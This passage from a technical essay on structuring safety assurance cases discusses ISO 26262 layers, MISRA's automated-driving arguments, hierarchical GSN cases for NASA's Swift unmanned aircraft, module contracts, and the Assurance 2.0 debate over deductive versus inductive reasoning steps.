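└── The design achieves safety goal 1
    ├── Rationale: implementing safety concept 1 achieves safety goal 1
    └── The design implements safety concept 1
        └── (the same pattern for technical and component requirements)
```

(The original also has claims that the vehicle's behaviour conforms to the goal and the concept, and several confidence claims.)

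Each step with a rationale has the same form:

(concept implemented IMPLIES goal achieved) AND concept implemented IMPLIES goal achieved

This argument is deductive, so any weakness must be in the premises. The folder for the functional safety concept will contain evidence that the car implements the concept. It will probably also contain a trace link to the safety goal, but the link records only that somebody derived the concept from the goal. In the example of the lightly loaded car, the trace link is correct even though the rationale is false.

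ISO 26262's documents therefore come closer to clean layers than DO-178C's objectives do. They give the levels in the right order and show where each rationale has to go. But a reader who has only the requirements and the test results can't tell whether meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level ones. Rushby's remark still holds, although here the structure is known and only the reasons for it are missing.

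Because the pattern repeats at each level, a carmaker can write the argument only as far as the functional safety concept and leave the rest to the electronics supplier. Suppliers often start work years before they have a customer, so they have to guess the safety goals. If they write down their rationale, the eventual customer can see which guesses to confirm.

### Where the document levels blur

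Real projects are less tidy than the table of four levels. Rivett notes that the standard uses the levels to explain its ideas, and that any level can have subdivisions. Some documents also belong in two places. For example, the hardware-software interface specification has to stay consistent with both designs, so either team may need to change it.

It is also hard to trace a single hazard down through the levels. One safety goal can cover several hazardous events, and in Rivett's suspension example the technical safety concept serves all the functional safety concepts. This matters when someone changes a requirement. Suppose the engineers reduce the threshold for the pedal sensors from 5% to 1% as a further precaution against unintended acceleration. Small, harmless differences between the sensors will now cut the car's power more often, perhaps while it is overtaking. The new threshold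 reduces the risk from one hazard but increases the risk from another, so the engineers can't judge it by following only one branch of the tree.

Information also has to travel upwards. Engineers designing the hardware may discover a new hazard, which then needs a grade and a safety goal at the top level.

Rivett abandoned the single hierarchy when extending the argument to mechanical parts, such as the compressor and air springs of the suspension. Mechanical and electronic engineers refine the same system separately, and there is no lower level at which one description covers both. The thesis instead divides the work into chunks, each with its own argument, which pass requirements to one another. Combining the chunks is still a problem, because two chunks may each do slightly more than required, which is harmless separately, but together produce unwanted behaviour.

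### Turning process steps into claims

If the standard already has an order, perhaps converting its clauses one at a time would produce the argument. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues tried this at McMaster University in Canada with a Toyota research group. They wanted a template that a carmaker could prepare for a family of products, such as adaptive cruise control, before building any of them. The template would specify the claims, the kinds of evidence they need and the criteria for accepting that evidence.

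One of their ten principles is "Flip-It". Part 3 of the standard tells developers to define the item, start the safety life cycle, analyse the hazards and write the functional safety concept, in that order. The group turned each step into a claim and reversed the sequence:

```
Functional safety concept is verified
└── Safety goals are verified
    └── Safety plan exists, and is refined if necessary
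        └── Product is defined as an item
```

This looks like a chain of argument steps, and Chowdhury and colleagues wrote that the top claim depends "solely" on the one below. But consider what the top step would have to mean:

safety goals verified IMPLIES functional safety concept verified

Verified safety goals don't imply a verified functional safety concept, because a team can finish verifying the goals before anybody has written the concept. The order of the process shows only that the team needs the goals first, so a verified concept implies verified goals. An argument requires the opposite implication, and turning the list of steps upside down doesn't make that implication true. The same problem occurs further down the list, since defining a product doesn't produce a safety plan.

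Adding a premise that the concept is sufficient to achieve the goals, with a reason to believe it, could repair the step. This is the rationale Birch and colleagues wanted, and it depends on the particular car. As it stands, the chain is a checklist arranged as a tree. Flip-It is a major part of the template, since the group found that it applied to 218 of the standard's 349 core requirements.

Other parts of the template are more like an argument. Under the "Conjunctive" principle, a claim rests on several others together. For example, the claim that the ASIL is correct rests on claims that the engineers correctly estimated severity, exposure and controllability. The standard assigns an ASIL to every combination of the three, so if the estimates are right and nobody misreads the table, the ASIL must be right. In the standard, the process step is only to estimate the severity. The group added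 "correctly", which turns the record of that step into a claim that someone has to defend.

The same principle can also produce a checklist. The definition of a cruise control system has six subclaims, one for each kind of information the standard requires, and each states that the information is "described adequately". Whether this is more than a checklist depends on the criteria for "adequately". For some evidence, the template supplies criteria taken from elsewhere in the standard.

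To address missed hazards, such as H4 in the control system, the group requires an additional claim about the search for hazards, supported by the thoroughness of the process, its results and the expertise of the people involved. This requirement applies to few clauses, but the group considered its effect large. Here too, the template becomes an argument because the group added something it would not have got by converting a process step.

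A template of this kind helps a team plan by showing early what evidence it will need. But people may mistake the completed template for a safety case. In 2013, Birch and colleagues had already seen safety cases that focused on process and, at worst, did little more than take ISO 26262 and "recapitulate its requirements in a different form".

### Layers in automated driving

Automated driving makes it harder to base an argument's structure on one standard. A car can hit someone without any malfunction, for instance because its designers never considered a certain kind of junction. In *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy*, Ward, Birch and Cousen (2017) proposed extending MISRA's approach to matters beyond ISO 26262, including cyber security and the way people interact with the car. They wanted a single argument because these matters affect one another and no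 one industry standard covers them all.

In *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2020), Birch, Blackburn and colleagues rejected arguments of the form "the system is safe because it complies with standard X". The newer standards set broad objectives and don't define how much risk is reasonable, so compliance alone can't show that a system is safe. MISRA's working group instead divided the top claim into four states, based on whether the automated feature is active and whether the car is within the conditions the designers intended the feature for.

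For example, if fog comes down while a feature is driving the car in a motorway traffic jam, the car passes from "active, inside" to "active, outside". The feature then has to notice the change and either hand over to an alert driver or bring the car to a safe condition. An author working from a list of components could easily overlook this transition. The four states cover every case, because two yes-or-no questions have only four combinations of answers, but people can still miss hazards within a state. The group expected to sort the detailed claims by rationale, satisfaction, means and environment, as before.

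MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) divides the claim that personal transport causes no harm into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. A separate tree divides the claim about the vehicle by lifecycle phase: development, manufacture, operation and decommissioning. MISRA calls these "overlapping layers of a complex picture" and does not intend the two trees to connect directly. Here "layers" means different views of the same subject, neither of which supports the other.

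MISRA warns that the top claim may be false even if the claims about the vehicle, the occupants and the roads are all true, because one party may have relied on a wrong assumption about another. For example, a carmaker might assume that road authorities will repaint faded lane markings within a month, while the authorities assume that automated cars can manage without them. Each party's argument could be sound given its own assumptions, and the car could still leave its lane.

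No organisation is responsible for checking such assumptions against each other, and nobody currently produces a single argument for the whole. In *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads*, Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn (2025) describe the traditional safety argument for roads as effectively undocumented, and they are trying to work out how autonomous vehicles change it. MISRA would like each organisation to publish its important assumptions about the others, but thinks this is unlikely because the industry is highly competitive and protects its intellectual property.

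## The Swift unmanned aircraft: dividing a safety case too large to read whole

Even when one organisation holds the whole argument, it can be too long for anyone to follow. The Swift was an unmanned aircraft under development at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) wrote one "slice" of a preliminary safety case for it, arguing from the safety of the whole system down to the signals for two control surfaces. The slice covered only two of the 14 failure hazards in their analysis but contained 220 claims. Denney and Pai's later paper, *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, mentions a slice for an unmanned aircraft with more than 500 elements, counting strategies, evidence and notes as well as claims.

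An author can make such a case easier to handle by folding parts of the diagram into boxes, or by dividing it into modules for different teams. People call the results hierarchical, but the word then has two meanings. In one, a claim rests on lower claims and loses support if they are false. In the other, a box contains part of the diagram, as a computer folder contains files, and putting a claim in the box adds no support for it.

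### From the whole aircraft to 51 lines of code

The main line of the slice looks like this, without its other branches and some intermediate claims:

```
The Swift is safe (at a given site, in given weather, for a given mission)
└── Failure hazards of the aircraft during descent are under control
    └── Avionics failures during descent are under control
        └── Software failures during descent are under control
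            └── The avionics software is correct
                └── The autopilot is correct
                    └── The controller for each control surface is correct
                        ├── The aileron signal is correct
                        │   └── (generated automatically)
                        └── The elevator signal is correct
                            └── (generated automatically)
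```

(Ailerons roll an aircraft and elevators pitch it up or down.)

The NASA team could have ordered the upper levels differently. Dividing by phase of flight first helps with hazards that matter only at certain times. A failed nose wheel actuator, for instance, is harmless during cruise but dangerous just before touchdown. Dividing by subsystem first makes the case easier to maintain. The team expected the choice to affect the shape of the whole case but did not test this.

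People wrote the upper part of the safety case from the hazard analysis, and a program called AutoCert generated 152 of the 220 claims. AutoCert starts from a property that the finished signal should have and works backwards through the calculation. For example, the aileron signal depends on the roll error, the difference between the current and desired roll. The desired roll depends on the heading error, and so on back to the sensor readings.

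At each stage AutoCert produces formulas that automated theorem provers try to prove. The provers proved all 51 for the ailerons and all 13 for the elevators. Most were about small corrections in the code. For example, if the roll error comes out as 190 degrees, the code subtracts a full turn to get −170, and a prover confirms that the result is still a roll error.

The size of a safety case is a poor measure of how much of the system it covers. More than two-thirds of the claims are about the code for these two signals, which is only 51 lines long, while 12 of the 14 hazards have no claims.

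### Folding a fragment into a box

Denney and Whiteside (2012), in *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, added boxes to GSN and called the result a "hicase". A reader can open a box to see the argument inside or close it to see a single symbol. Closing boxes shortens the displayed argument, but a reviewer still has just as many steps to check.

The simplest kind of box is hierarchical evidence. Under each formula, the Swift diagram showed the proof strategy, the prover's name, a reference to the proof file and other details. This fragment was finished and no claim led out of it, so a reader could treat it as one item of evidence. But the provers relied on axioms about geometry and navigation that nobody had yet validated in 2011, and a reader who sees only a closed box labelled "proof" can't tell whether those axioms are right.

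A hierarchical strategy groups several steps of an argument but leaves some claims outside the group, still to be supported. In the argument about descent, Denney and Whiteside combined two successive strategies into one, "Correctness argument over architectural breakdown". A hierarchical goal groups related claims, such as a set of functional requirements. Denney and Whiteside found fewer uses for hierarchical goals in real cases.

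Boxes can also hide claims that the developers consider trivial. Here is a fragment about the autopilot's design, with the labels shortened:

```
OPEN
The autopilot design is safe
└── [ Box: the strategies, plus two claims and their evidence
    │     - The controller software is properly initialised
    │     - The current, previous and next waypoints are properly defined ]
    └── The specification for computing the angle of attack is correct

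CLOSED
The autopilot design is safe
└── [ Box ]
    └── The specification for computing the angle of attack is correct
```

(The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Waypoints are the positions that the aircraft flies between.)

With the box closed, a claim about the whole design seems to rest on a single formula, which looks like one of SCSC's leaps of faith. Opening the box shows the missing claims.

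Denney and Whiteside take the deep tree below the remaining claim as some evidence that it is more important than the hidden ones. But the depth of a tree shows how much argument a claim needed, not how much harm would follow if it were false. The 2011 hazard analysis lists a failure of the waypoint data as a separate hazard. With the wrong waypoints, a perfectly controlled aircraft could fly out of its permitted area. The waypoint claim may therefore be unsafe to skip even if it is easy to support.

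Folding was more clearly useful for the aileron proof, which Denney and Whiteside say people could not read before. Once they hid the side conditions, the diagram followed the order of the calculation, from aileron signal to desired roll to desired heading. They thought this made the proof clearer to an expert who knew the system, but they designed the method themselves and report no trial with other readers.

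### What may go into a box

The rules for boxes are meant to ensure that opening all of them gives back an ordinary safety case. Formally, a hicase consists of a set of nodes, a label giving each node's type, and two relations, "is connected to" and "is inside". These relations are the two meanings of hierarchy, and the definition keeps them separate by not allowing a path of arrows from a node inside a box to that box.

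In plain words, the other main rules are:

- A box must fit where an ordinary node of its type would fit. A strategy box has a claim above it, and any nodes just below it must be claims. An evidence box has nothing below it, and every claim inside must lead to evidence.
- An arrow from outside stops at the edge of the box, and an arrow going out starts from a node inside.
- The contents of a box have only one starting point.
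- Boxes can sit inside one another but can't partly overlap.

To unfold a hicase, one removes the boxes and connects each incoming arrow to the first node inside the box. The printed formula would connect it to every node inside, which can't be the intention. The 2012 report only sketches a proof that this works. Denney, Pai and Whiteside later proved in *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* that the main operations for building and changing hicases are correct.

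These rules help to explain why the folders for aviation software failed to form layers. In the flight computer example, the requirements folder held the top and bottom claims of a chain of three. If that folder were a box, the arrow from the middle claim to the bottom one would cross its edge, which the rules forbid. A permitted box contains one connected piece of the argument, so closing it leaves the levels intact. Evidence sorted by artefact can therefore form layers only if each group is a connected piece, and checking that requires knowing what supports what.

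Under the 2012 rule, a box counted as unfinished only if it contained an unfinished node of its own type, so a closed strategy box could look finished while hiding an unsupported claim. In Denney and Pai's later version, any unfinished node makes the box unfinished.

Assumptions are harder, because Denney and Whiteside put them inside the box with the strategies they belong to. In GSN, an assumption attached to a strategy applies to everything below it. Suppose a strategy in the autopilot box assumed a steady wind. The claim about the angle of attack would depend on that assumption, but a reader of the closed diagram would see only the claim. Unfolding the box would recover the original argument exactly, but until then the reader would think the claim covered gusty weather too. Denney and Whiteside acknowledge that they had not carefully considered assumptions and context.

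### Separate cases for separate teams

A reader can open a box only if the whole diagram is available. When several companies build a system, each may write its own part of the case and show the others very little of it.

In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (1998), Bishop and Bloomfield proposed a hierarchy of subsidiary safety cases. Evidence in one case can be a claim established by another case below it. In their example, the top case sets a limit on the probability of an accident at an industrial plant. This limit becomes targets for the plant's safety functions, then for the computer system, and finally for its hardware and software. General properties become more specific at lower levels, so "security", for instance, becomes encryption, passwords and network isolation. A customer can require a subcontractor to deliver a subsystem's safety case along with the subsystem.

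They wanted developers to plan these cases during design, partly because leaving them until later is expensive. Assessing the software of the computerised protection system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken. The delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars.

GSN modules serve a similar purpose. Each module holds a separate argument and has an interface, which lists the claims it offers to other modules and those it needs them to support. To use a claim from another module, an author adds an "away goal", which repeats the claim word for word and names the module it came from. The author can't break the claim down there, because its support belongs in the original module. The claim about target hardware performance that Rushby imported into the software argument could be an away goal.

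The interface can hide the rest of the argument, for example to protect trade secrets. But SCSC requires it to include all the context and assumptions that apply to each published claim, even those inherited from higher in the argument. A closed hicase box hides this context and these assumptions.

Grouping claims into modules also doesn't have to preserve their levels. SCSC allows two modules to support each other as long as their claims don't form a circle, so a diagram of modules can have arrows running both ways between two of them even when the argument is sound.

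### When "correct" changes its meaning

An away goal repeats a claim word for word, but the team that uses it may understand the words differently from the team that proved it. Suppose a plant can accept one accident in 10,000 years, and its protection system has to act ten times a year. A supplier shows that the system's "failure rate is below 1 in 10,000", meaning per demand. At ten demands a year, this allows for a failure every 1,000 years, but if the plant's engineers read the figure as per year, they will think they have met their target.

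In a less obvious example, the handwritten and generated parts of the Swift case meet at a claim that the controller is correct for the aileron signal. Correctness matters in the handwritten part because incorrect software behaviour could be unsafe. A reader would naturally take "correct" to mean that the ailerons move as they should.

The provers established only the formal requirement that the output represents a desired aileron setting. The proof assumes that the controller's update function turns a roll error into such a setting, and AutoCert does not look inside functions of this kind. It would therefore detect code that passed the function a heading error instead of a roll error, but not a setting inside the function that made the ailerons move twice as far as they should. Denney and colleagues say that testing or inspection has to provide the evidence for such functions.

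The proof also has 20 external assumptions. Most are about the inputs, for example, that a certain variable represents the current heading. Two require the aircraft to be in particular flight modes, following the line between two waypoints (cross-track mode) and holding a commanded altitude. The claim doesn't mention a flight mode, and the upper argument is about descent, so somebody has to check that the aircraft uses only these modes during descent.

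| | What the upper argument needs | What the proof provides |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The ailerons move as they should | The calculation uses the right kinds of quantity in the right order |
| Flight modes | All those used during descent | Cross-track steering and a commanded altitude |
| Inputs | Correct readings from the real sensors | An assumption that each input is what its name suggests |
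| Controller function | It responds by the right amount | An assumption that it meets its specification |

A GSN contract records such differences and how they are resolved. It can be a table or a small argument. SCSC recommends four checks: match each claim that needs support with a claim that might provide it, compare their contexts, confirm that every cited element exists, and decide whether the support is sufficient. In SCSC's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but another guarantees it only from Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid even if the argument for weekdays is perfect.

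For the ailerons, a contract would have to state exactly what "correct" covers, in which flight modes it applies, and what the proof assumes. It would also need either an argument that this is enough for descent or other evidence to cover what is missing.

SCSC says that recording the right context is perhaps the most critical part of using modules well, and that it is extremely difficult for complex systems. It suggests checklists of known errors, such as mismatched units, but warns about less obvious ones. For example, engineers may have run their tests on a processor that runs at a different speed from the product's, and a contract can't resolve that difference if neither team has noticed it.

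### Turning context into premises

Rushby objects that the notations leave context and assumptions loosely defined. He treats an assumption as one more premise, whereas GSN attaches it with a different arrow from the one it uses for support. When Denney and Whiteside translated GSN into mathematics, they concluded that the difference between the two arrows had "no semantic content" and served only to inform the reader. This supports Rushby's objection, since a reviewer needs to know what follows logically if an assumption is false.

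The 2021 version of the GSN standard offers a partial answer. It states that context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. Nothing in the supporting argument should contradict the context. Authors can also attach a separate argument explaining why they trust a piece of context, such as a list of hazards.

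These rules clarify where context applies, but not always which claims it adds to the argument. A context box may contain a full statement, such as "The aircraft descends in cross-track mode", or just the title of a document, such as "Flight mode description". A title is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise. The reviewer has to read the document and decide which of its statements the argument depends on.

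Contract-based design, a method from computer science, deals with assumptions more directly. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) applies it to assurance cases. Both authors work at DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment. In their method, a contract is a list of assumptions and a guarantee for a single component, unlike a GSN contract, which connects modules. The team responsible for the component has to argue from the assumptions to the guarantee. Separate modules contain the arguments that one component's guarantee is enough to satisfy another's assumptions.

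Applied to the Swift, part of the argument might look like this:

cross-track mode AND correct inputs AND working controller function IMPLIES correct aileron signal

descent procedure followed IMPLIES cross-track mode

The controller team would be responsible for the upper line. The lower line connects their work to that of whoever writes the descent procedure. The Swift's software also has a "no flyback" version of cross-track mode, which the code treats as a separate mode. If the procedure allowed either version, the lower line would be false, and the engineers would know that the proof did not cover the whole descent. They could then extend the proof or change the procedure.

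Separating the lines also limits rework. If the descent procedure changes, the engineers have to re-examine the lower line, but the controller team's argument still holds. McGeorge and Glomsrud modified an earlier version of the method to get this benefit at the system level, where their argument relies on a stated assumption about a component instead of referring directly to that component's guarantee.

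This is a better answer to Rushby than a rule about where context applies, because the assumptions become premises again. But McGeorge and Glomsrud illustrate it with abstract components called C1, C2 and C3, so their paper doesn't show whether engineers on a real project would overlook fewer assumptions. They also leave experts in each field to decide whether the contracts are complete. If the controller team had forgotten to list the flight mode, there would be no lower line to check, and both teams' arguments could pass review.

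## Assurance 2.0: must every step between claims be deductive?

A reviewer would be more likely to notice a forgotten flight mode if the premises of every step had to guarantee its conclusion. The reviewer could imagine the aircraft in another mode, see that the guarantee fails, and send the argument back. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed nearly this rule for the steps between claims in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*. They wanted assurance to stop slowing innovation, and admitted that stricter arguments might seem an odd way to achieve that.

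The rule has exceptions, since reasoning should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) add that if even one inductive step remains in a finished case, reviewers should label the whole case "inductive" and examine it with particular suspicion.

### Separating reasoning from evidence

The rule covers reasoning steps but not evidential ones, so authors first have to split mixed steps, as in the car example. Rushby calls the result "simple form". One of the manifesto's examples is a reliability claim based on random tests, as in some nuclear systems. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

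```
MIXED STEP
C    With 95% confidence, the software fails in fewer than
     1 in 1,000 demands
├── E1   Report of 3,000 tests
└── SC1  The test process is sound

SIMPLE FORM
C    (as above)
├── SC2  The software passed 3,000 tests in a row without a failure
│   └── E1   Report of 3,000 tests
├── SC1  The test process is sound
│   ├── The test oracle is sound
│   ├── The test procedure is sound
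│   ├── The tested software is the software that people will use
│   └── Side-claim: nothing else can make the test process unsound
└── Side-claim: the theory of statistical testing applies here
```

(A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. A test oracle is whatever decides if a test result is correct, such as a second program.)

To split the mixed step, the author only had to add SC2, which has to say that the software passed 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. "The software passed 3,000 tests" is too weak, because software that fails half its tests will also pass 3,000 of them after about 6,000 attempts. The mixed step had no sentence between the report and C, so there was no wording for anyone to question.

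The step to C can be deductive even though the software may still fail, because C includes the uncertainty. If the tests were random, realistic and independent, and all 3,000 succeeded, the 95% follows by calculation.

### Weighing the evidence

Any report can be wrong, so evidential steps are always inductive. Reviewers weigh the evidence for a claim, and once the weight passes some threshold, they treat the claim as a "settled fact" that the reasoning steps can use.

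Bloomfield and Rushby want the weight to reflect how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. If *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, then

weight = [P(e if c) − P(e if not c)] ÷ [P(e if c) + P(e if not c)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the evidence for the test oracle is that it performed well on the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed. An oracle might have had a 90% chance of doing well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one, in which case the weight is zero. If the team instead checks the oracle against the new requirements, and a sound oracle has a 90% chance of passing but an unsound one only 10%, the weight is 0.8.

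They don't usually recommend calculating such figures, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are usually enough. The benefit comes from having to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

Evidence that supports a claim doesn't always support what the claim implies. In Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the chance that the card is red stays at 1 in 2. Rushby's remedy is to require evidence for every part of a claim, so here the author would also need evidence that the card is a heart. A threshold on the claim's probability would also help, because a card that is 99% likely to be the ace of hearts is at least 99% likely to be red.

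### Forty small steps or one large one

On this view, the hierarchy makes a large case reviewable. Suppose every claim rests on three subclaims and the tree has four levels of reasoning steps. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 steps, and the 81 claims at the bottom rest on evidence. A reviewer can check all the reasoning by asking forty times whether three statements imply a fourth. Without the intermediate claims, the reviewer would have to ask once whether 81 statements imply the top claim. The tree contains more premises (120 instead of 81), but a person can answer each of the forty questions.

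Changes are also easier to review. If a team reruns a test and the new report still supports the claim above it, none of the forty steps needs another review. If that bottom claim has to change, the reviewer rechecks at most four steps, with twelve premises in total, as long as the tree has no cross-links.

This depends on getting a yes or a no at each step. Rushby points out that when someone labels a step inductive, either the gap is too small to matter and the label could have been "deductive", or something elsewhere in the case fills the gap and a reviewer can't judge the step by itself.

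Some methods calculate confidence in the top claim by weighing all the evidence together. Rushby calls this "flattening" the argument, because it has the same effect as removing the subclaims. Suppose the 3,000 tests were run on version 4 of the software, but a code inspection was done on version 5, which customers will receive. The two reports look like strong evidence when weighed together. In the tree, however, the claim that the tested software is the software people will use is false, so C loses its support. A careful analyst could include version numbers in the calculation, but would have to work out what each report has to show, which is most of the work of writing the argument. Rushby objects that flattening leaves only a collection of evidence, which developers already had with DO-178C.

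### A missing premise of unknown size

Rushby's main argument against inductive reasoning steps starts from their general form:

p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn SUGGESTS c

If the premises only suggest the conclusion, something must be missing. Call it *a*:

a AND p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c

If nobody can imagine any *a* that would complete the step, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows what *a* is, leaving it out is irresponsible. So in any inductive step that a responsible author leaves in a case, *a* is unknown, and nobody can estimate how much doubt it causes. Adding confidence claims doesn't help, because nobody can tell when there are enough.

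This goes too far, because people can sometimes estimate how often something is missing without knowing what it is. Suppose a company reviews 200 of its hazard analyses and finds that 10 missed a hazard that turned up later. It can reasonably put the chance that its next analysis will miss a hazard at 5% or more, even though it can't name that hazard.

Rushby could accept that figure and still keep the rule. The 5% would be doubt about the claim "H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards", which rests on evidence about the method of analysis. The step from the hazards to safety would stay deductive, and the total doubt would not change. Rushby comes close to saying this when discussing cheaper cases for less critical systems, where one could either accept a claim on weaker evidence or weaken the claim to fit the evidence and let the next step be inductive. Rushby admits that the two may seem equivalent,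 but prefers to keep the claim for the "pragmatic" reason that we know how to check deductive steps.

The dispute is therefore partly about where to record a doubt. I think Rushby has the stronger argument on this point, because a reviewer can challenge the sentence "These are the only hazards" but has nothing specific to challenge in an arrow labelled "suggests".

Authors can also follow the rule without achieving anything, because adding the premise "if p1 to pn are true, then so is c" makes any step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest a placeholder for unfinished cases, a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and has no evidence under it. The placeholder keeps the gap visible until someone replaces it with a substantive premise.

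Finding that premise can be hard. In a teaching example by Holloway, a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The case gives four reasons: Tim has met all the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Tim could still be a dangerous driver even if all four are true.

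Bloomfield and Rushby would ask experts to write a separate theory of how safely young men drive. The father's argument would cite the theory and add side-claims that it is credible and applies to Tim. This helps because experts can review the theory once and many cases can then use it. But the theory would presumably rest on statistics about other drivers, so although the argument is now deductive, the father is no more certain that Tim resembles them.

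Deduction is most useful where the subject is close to mathematics. *PLACIDUS* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2024) defines a small version of GSN in Lean, a program that checks proofs. One of its templates divides a claim about everything in a set into claims about smaller sets. The step is valid if the smaller sets cover the whole. Suppose the claim is that a medical pump works at every flow rate up to 100 millilitres an hour, and the subclaims cover rates below 50 and rates above 50. A human reviewer could easily miss that these leave out exactly 50, but the step couldn't be proved in Lean. Lean can't check whether flow rate is the right thing to worry about. Murphy and colleagues say this kind of formal checking takes a lot of effort, which they reduce by proving a template once and reusing it.

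### The case for inductive steps

Even physicists may be unable to list every premise their reasoning needs. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but not if it is stuck in an unyielding case, or if someone is hammering one end flat. The list of such provisos has no obvious end. The philosopher Carl Hempel saw this as a problem for how scientists test their theories, though other philosophers disagree. If physicists can't list every condition for the expansion of a metal bar, engineers can hardly do so for a new aircraft. On this view, every reasoning step is inductive, and people who call a step deductive are overconfident.

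Rushby concedes that nobody can rule out unknown conditions and that, philosophically, the deductive label is "hubris", but defends it on practical grounds. Someone who writes an inductive step accepts that the claim may depend on conditions besides those listed, while someone who writes a deductive step asserts that the listed conditions are the only ones that matter and that "this is where we make our stand". Rushby believes that this assertion provokes more effective review. It might, but a tired reviewer could also trust a step more because it is labelled "deductive", and Rushby cites no experiment on how reviewers respond.

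Simplifications cause a related problem. Engineers often reason from statements they know to be false, such as that a valve closes instantly, but a deductive argument with a false premise doesn't establish its conclusion. *Understanding* (2026), which compares Assurance 2.0 with the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, uses her term "felicitous falsehoods" for such statements. It argues that side-claims can justify them, but that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly. For the valve, the side-claim might be that it closes within 20 milliseconds and the system has 500 milliseconds to spare.

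#### Toulmin's model

Stephen Toulmin objected in the 1950s that formal logic suits few of the arguments people make. In one of his examples, almost no Swedes are Roman Catholic and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not Roman Catholic. This is a good argument, even though its conclusion could be false when its premises are true. His model of such arguments has six parts, which the table applies to the software tests.

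| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The software will act when people need it |
| Grounds | The facts behind it | It passed 3,000 tests in a row |
| Warrant | Why the facts support the claim | Software that passes many realistic tests usually works in service |
| Backing | Why to trust the warrant | Records of earlier systems |
| Qualifier | How strong the claim is | Almost certainly |
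| Rebuttal | When the claim would fail | Unless the tests left out conditions that occur in service |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes this model as the foundation of all safety argument notations. The model makes the strength of a claim and its exceptions explicit. It also suits arguments that have to accommodate new information, such as those about an aircraft, which may be in service for thirty years while people learn a lot about it. If Peterson turns out to attend Mass every Sunday, both premises are still true but the conclusion now looks wrong. A supporter of deduction has to say that the argument had another premise all along, that we know nothing else relevant about Peterson.

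Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on assurance cases is unfortunate. Logic lets people check the reasoning separately from the subject matter, and Toulmin gave this up to deal with fields such as ethics, where people may never agree on the premises. Engineers who disagree about a premise can usually find out whether it is true. Rushby also observes that assurance cases don't seem to use Toulmin's qualifier, even in notations that accept inductive steps. If authors believe some steps are weaker than others, their diagrams should show which ones.

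#### Separate confidence arguments

In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues at York and the University of Virginia proposed keeping inductive steps but moving the reasons for trusting them into a separate confidence argument. In their paper, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. For example, "The pump stops when the line is blocked" belongs in the safety argument, and "The testers followed the procedure" in the confidence argument.

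Small black rectangles called assurance claim points connect the two. An author can put one on the link between a claim and its subclaims, or on a link to context or evidence. The confidence argument for that link has to show that there are grounds to believe it, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that these gaps are too small to cause concern.

Hawkins and colleagues had seen single arguments that tried to do both jobs become "voluminous, rambling", with material included "just in case". Rushby quotes this diagnosis approvingly but thinks the remedy only makes cases easier to read, since it gives no guidance on how much a confidence argument contributes. Hawkins and colleagues do leave any calculation of confidence to others, but readability matters a great deal in a document people use to decide whether something is safe.

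Hawkins's example of an insulin pump shows where the approaches differ. The pump's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Then the developers learn that people have had allergic reactions to the material of such pumps.

In an Assurance 2.0 case, the allergy removes support for the top claim, as H4 does in Rushby's version of the control system. In Hawkins's version, the hazard log is context for the argument, and the case's author has already attached a challenge to it: "The hazard log may be incomplete." The developers add the allergy to the log, write a confidence argument about how they compiled the list, and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

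Monitoring is easy to overlook if one thinks only about logic, because it doesn't make the original list complete and so can't repair a deductive step. But it may protect more patients than more argument about the list would. In Hawkins's method, monitoring is one of five responses to a challenge. The others are to rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, or add an argument about how people will operate the system.

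Hawkins also doubts that notation is the main problem. People often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it is too late to influence the design. Deductive steps would do little to help a case written that late. To address this, Hawkins has authors stop after each level of the tree, look for challenges and deal with them before going further.

Neither side has shown that its method leads to safer systems. Hawkins's pump is a simplified illustration. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers but give no details. In 2015, Rushby wrote that only experiments could settle the matter, perhaps by reworking existing cases.

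### Adding up small doubts

Suppose a top claim needs twenty bottom claims, each 99% likely to be true, and all the reasoning is deductive. If the claims are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Without assuming independence, one can add up the doubts instead:

1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.80

The second figure is a guaranteed minimum because it assumes the worst case, in which no two of the twenty claims are false together and each adds a full 1% to the chance that at least one is false. If all twenty doubts have the same cause, the claims are either all true or all false, and the chance that they are all true is 99%.

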